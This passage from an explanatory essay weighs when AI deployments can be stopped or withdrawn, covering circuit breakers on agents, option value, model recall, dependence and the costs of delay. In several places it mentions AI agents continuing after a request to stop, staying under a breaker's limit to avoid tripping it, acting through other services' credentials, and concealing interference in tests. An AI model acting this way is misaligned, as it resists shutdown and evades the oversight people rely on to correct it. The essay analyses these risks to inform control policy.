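Companies can use this kind of breaker to catch some faults in AI agents. They can count the payments an agent makes, the emails it sends or the files it deletes, and cut off its access when the number is abnormal. Such a limit would catch an agent that malfunctioned as Knight's system did, but not one that gave a thousand customers bad pension advice at an ordinary pace, because nothing easy to count would look unusual.

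The breaker should be outside the agent, since Biyani and colleagues found in tests that models sometimes carry on after a genuine request to stop. It also has to cover every way the agent can act. If an agent has passwords for other services or can start new agents on other companies' computers, cutting one connection leaves it able to act elsewhere, just as pausing one contract on 6 May left other trading running. Unlike an electric current, an agent that knows the breaker's limit can also stay below it to avoid triggering it, as with the £99 payments discussed earlier.

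Stopping is not always safe either. An agent that handles hotel bookings can just stop, but one that balances a power grid needs a person or a simpler program to take over immediately. If many companies use the same model with the same limits, their agents may all stop at once, much as the trading firms' systems did.

AI can also help people respond faster. Suppose it takes 24 hours to find a flaw, 24 to write a fix and 24 to install it everywhere. If AI cuts finding and writing to an hour each, the whole response takes 26 hours instead of 72, and harm that doubles every 8 hours grows about 10-fold instead of 512-fold. But if attackers also use AI and the harm now doubles every 2 hours, it grows about 8,000-fold, which is worse than before either side had AI. How much the harm grows depends on the ratio of response time to doubling time, so defenders gain only if they speed up more than the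 threat does.

For now, AI often helps least with the slowest part of the response. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. In the PHP case, AI did not help a small business learn that it owned a vulnerable server. Automatic updates would help, although a faulty one would also reach everyone at once. Defenders do have one lasting advantage, since they can prepare filters, backups and spare systems before an attack begins.

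### The value of being able to withdraw

When people cannot respond in time, they may do better to wait. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when this is true for decisions that cannot be undone, such as developing a natural area. If people expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now called option value, which can justify waiting even for someone who does not mind risk.

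Suppose a firm can deploy an AI system that earns 10 this year. Next year the firm will learn whether the system goes on to earn 20 or to lose 40, and the two are equally likely.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy irrevocably now | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 40 | 0 |
| Wait, then deploy only if the news is good | ½ × 20 | 10 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if the news is bad | 10 + ½ × 20 | 20 |

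Waiting is better than deploying irreversibly because the firm avoids the loss of 40, although it gives up this year's 10. Deploying with the power to withdraw is better still. Reversibility can therefore justify deployment as well as caution, and a firm that wants to deploy early has a reason to invest in ways of withdrawing.

The table assumes that withdrawal always works. If it works in time with probability *r*, deploying now is worth 20*r*, so it beats waiting only when *r* is above one half. Response time matters because *r* falls as the system does harm faster than people can withdraw it.

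Waiting is worth 10 only because the firm learns the news without deploying. If nobody can learn anything until a system is in use, a firm that waits still faces an expected loss of 10 if it deploys next year. Its best choice is then to deploy now, provided it has some chance of withdrawing in time. A small trial can be the best choice if it provides most of the information and puts little at stake.

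### Recalling a model

Whether a developer can withdraw an AI model depends largely on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send requests to those servers. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. Customers lost access for less than three weeks, and the withdrawal did not destroy the models.

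This is good evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an emergency, because the company complied and no harm was doubling in the meantime. Withdrawal also does not undo what a model has already done. If an agent has published a secret, switching off the servers will not make it secret again, and if thieves have copied the weights, the developer no longer controls every copy.

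The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Moonshot can take down its download page but cannot delete copies on other people's computers, so it has to put any safeguard in before release. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Someone with enough skill and computing power might train the missing knowledge back in, and Moonshot could not stop them.

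A person has to download and run published weights, so they do not spread by themselves as a gene drive does. Their permanence also has advantages. A hospital that runs a published model will not lose it if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government intervenes, and outside researchers can examine the model in detail. Option value therefore favours publishing models whose worst effects people could tolerate or defend against, and is a reason to require much stronger evidence before publishing the rest.

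### Dependence

A hosted model can also become hard to withdraw, even if the model itself doesn't change. An insurer that gives its claims to an AI system can return to human staff after a month, because they still work there. After five years the staff have left, nobody has trained replacements, and the paperwork fits only the new system. If the developer switched the model off then, the insurer would have no ready way to process claims.

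In the earlier example, suppose withdrawal always works but costs the firm *c*. Deploying now is then worth 20 − *c*/2. At *c* = 20 it is no better than waiting, and above *c* = 40 the firm would rather bear the full loss than withdraw. A firm that measures *c* when it deploys may underestimate the later cost of withdrawal, which tends to rise with every year of use.

People's skills may fade as well. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, switching off the AI would not immediately restore the earlier detection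 rate, just as the lake stays green after farmers reduce their pollution. Patients would be worse off than if the centres had never used the AI, at least until the doctors recovered their skills.

Organizations can keep it practical to withdraw an AI by regularly doing some of the work without it. An airline can have its pilots fly by hand at regular intervals, and an insurer can have staff settle a tenth of its claims. This reduces the savings that made the AI attractive, so firms under competitive pressure will be tempted to stop. Gradual disempowerment would be the same growing dependence across a whole society, with no single decision that anyone could later reverse.

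### Extreme losses

If the worst loss in the example above were 40,000 instead of 40, deploying now would be better than waiting only if withdrawal failed less than once in 2,000 times. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when the loss has no obvious limit. He was writing about climate change, but he listed runaway computer systems among the other possible catastrophes.

Weitzman's argument is about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, and each loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer. These losses add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the average loss, which total about 1.1. But if each loss ten times larger is only ten times rarer, every one of them adds 1, and the average has no limit. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Weitzman argued that people know too little about extreme warming to rule out a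 fat tail. He also assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. From these premises he derived what he called the dismal theorem, that society could be willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid the danger.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. If the worst possible loss is finite, so is the average loss. He also objected that, by the same reasoning, people should spend without limit to prevent a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, but they do not. The reasoning also gives no guidance on how to divide a budget among several such dangers. In the climate model he tested, catastrophe happened only if governments failed to respond as the evidence came in.

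Nordhaus seems right that nobody should act on an infinite number. Weitzman accepted that limiting the value of avoiding catastrophe would make the answer finite, but he pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit, which analysts have little basis for choosing. He was also less confident than Nordhaus about late correction, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. They disagree partly about whether people can respond before the harm becomes irreversible.

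This suggests assessing AI agents differently depending on their use. If an agent schedules deliveries, the worst loss is limited and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well. If a system might escape everyone's control, the result of such an analysis depends almost entirely on the probability of the worst outcome, which is the number people know least about. Reliable ways of stopping the system are then worth more than a better estimate of its average benefit.

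### The costs of delay

Delay can also do permanent harm, as Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2023. He thinks people who want to slow AI down assume that the world will still make the same progress later. In his view progress is more fragile than that, and fear-driven regulation may stop a technology altogether. He believes such regulation has blocked most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years. If he is right, people have died from the smoke of coal plants that nuclear reactors would have replaced, and no later change of policy can undo those deaths.

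The history of nuclear power supports him only in part. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but France built most of its reactors within about fifteen years and gets around two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. High construction costs have also held the industry back, although regulation accounts for some of those costs.

Hanson also argues that people learn to control systems mainly by using them. Nobody in 1500, for example, could have done much to prepare for the weapons or organizations of the twentieth century. He expects the transition to an economy dominated by AI to take about a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. He doubts that one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, because it would have to keep its crucial innovation from every rival and manage its own enormous growth.

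The argument about learning is a strong reason for trials, but it supports irreversible deployments much less than ones people can withdraw. Learning how to control a model is less useful if thousands of people already have copies that nobody can change. The decade also offers limited reassurance, because Hanson expects the economy to double every few months or faster by the end of the transition, instead of every fifteen years. If it doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold in the two years a government might take to pass a law. People would have time to notice problems early in the transition but much less time to respond later, so they would need to prepare fast remedies in advance.

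When chatbots were new, Hanson remarked that they were very unlike self-improving agents with hidden intentions. Agents in 2026 can act independently for long periods, and a few have concealed their interference in laboratory tests. These developments remove some of the reassurance he drew from early chatbots, though they do not establish that a sudden takeover is likely.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the harm that delay could do to individuals. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. In one simple calculation, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Developing it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that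 it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

That calculation compares developing superintelligence now with never developing it. The choice between now and next year is much closer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay deprives about 0.6% of people of a long life they would otherwise have had. On this simple account, the delay is worthwhile if a year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best course is often to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could study the system directly during that pause, and safety work might progress fastest then. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

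Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, and that choice largely determines the result. In a 2003 paper, he calculated that if future generations count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The surgery comparison also fits a patient better than a population, because a patient can consent to her own operation, and if it kills her, other people survive. The simple calculation has only two outcomes, long lives or death for everyone. It leaves out the possibility that a few people use a superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently. Surviving might not be a benefit then, and nobody could correct the mistake.

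He is right, though, that waiting can also be irreversible, because people who die while a treatment is delayed lose every option. But many of the benefits may not require superintelligence, and weaker systems that developers can still withdraw might help find treatments sooner. His plan to build quickly and then pause also requires developers to recognize the right moment to stop, stop even if competitors keep going, and keep the system contained while they study it.
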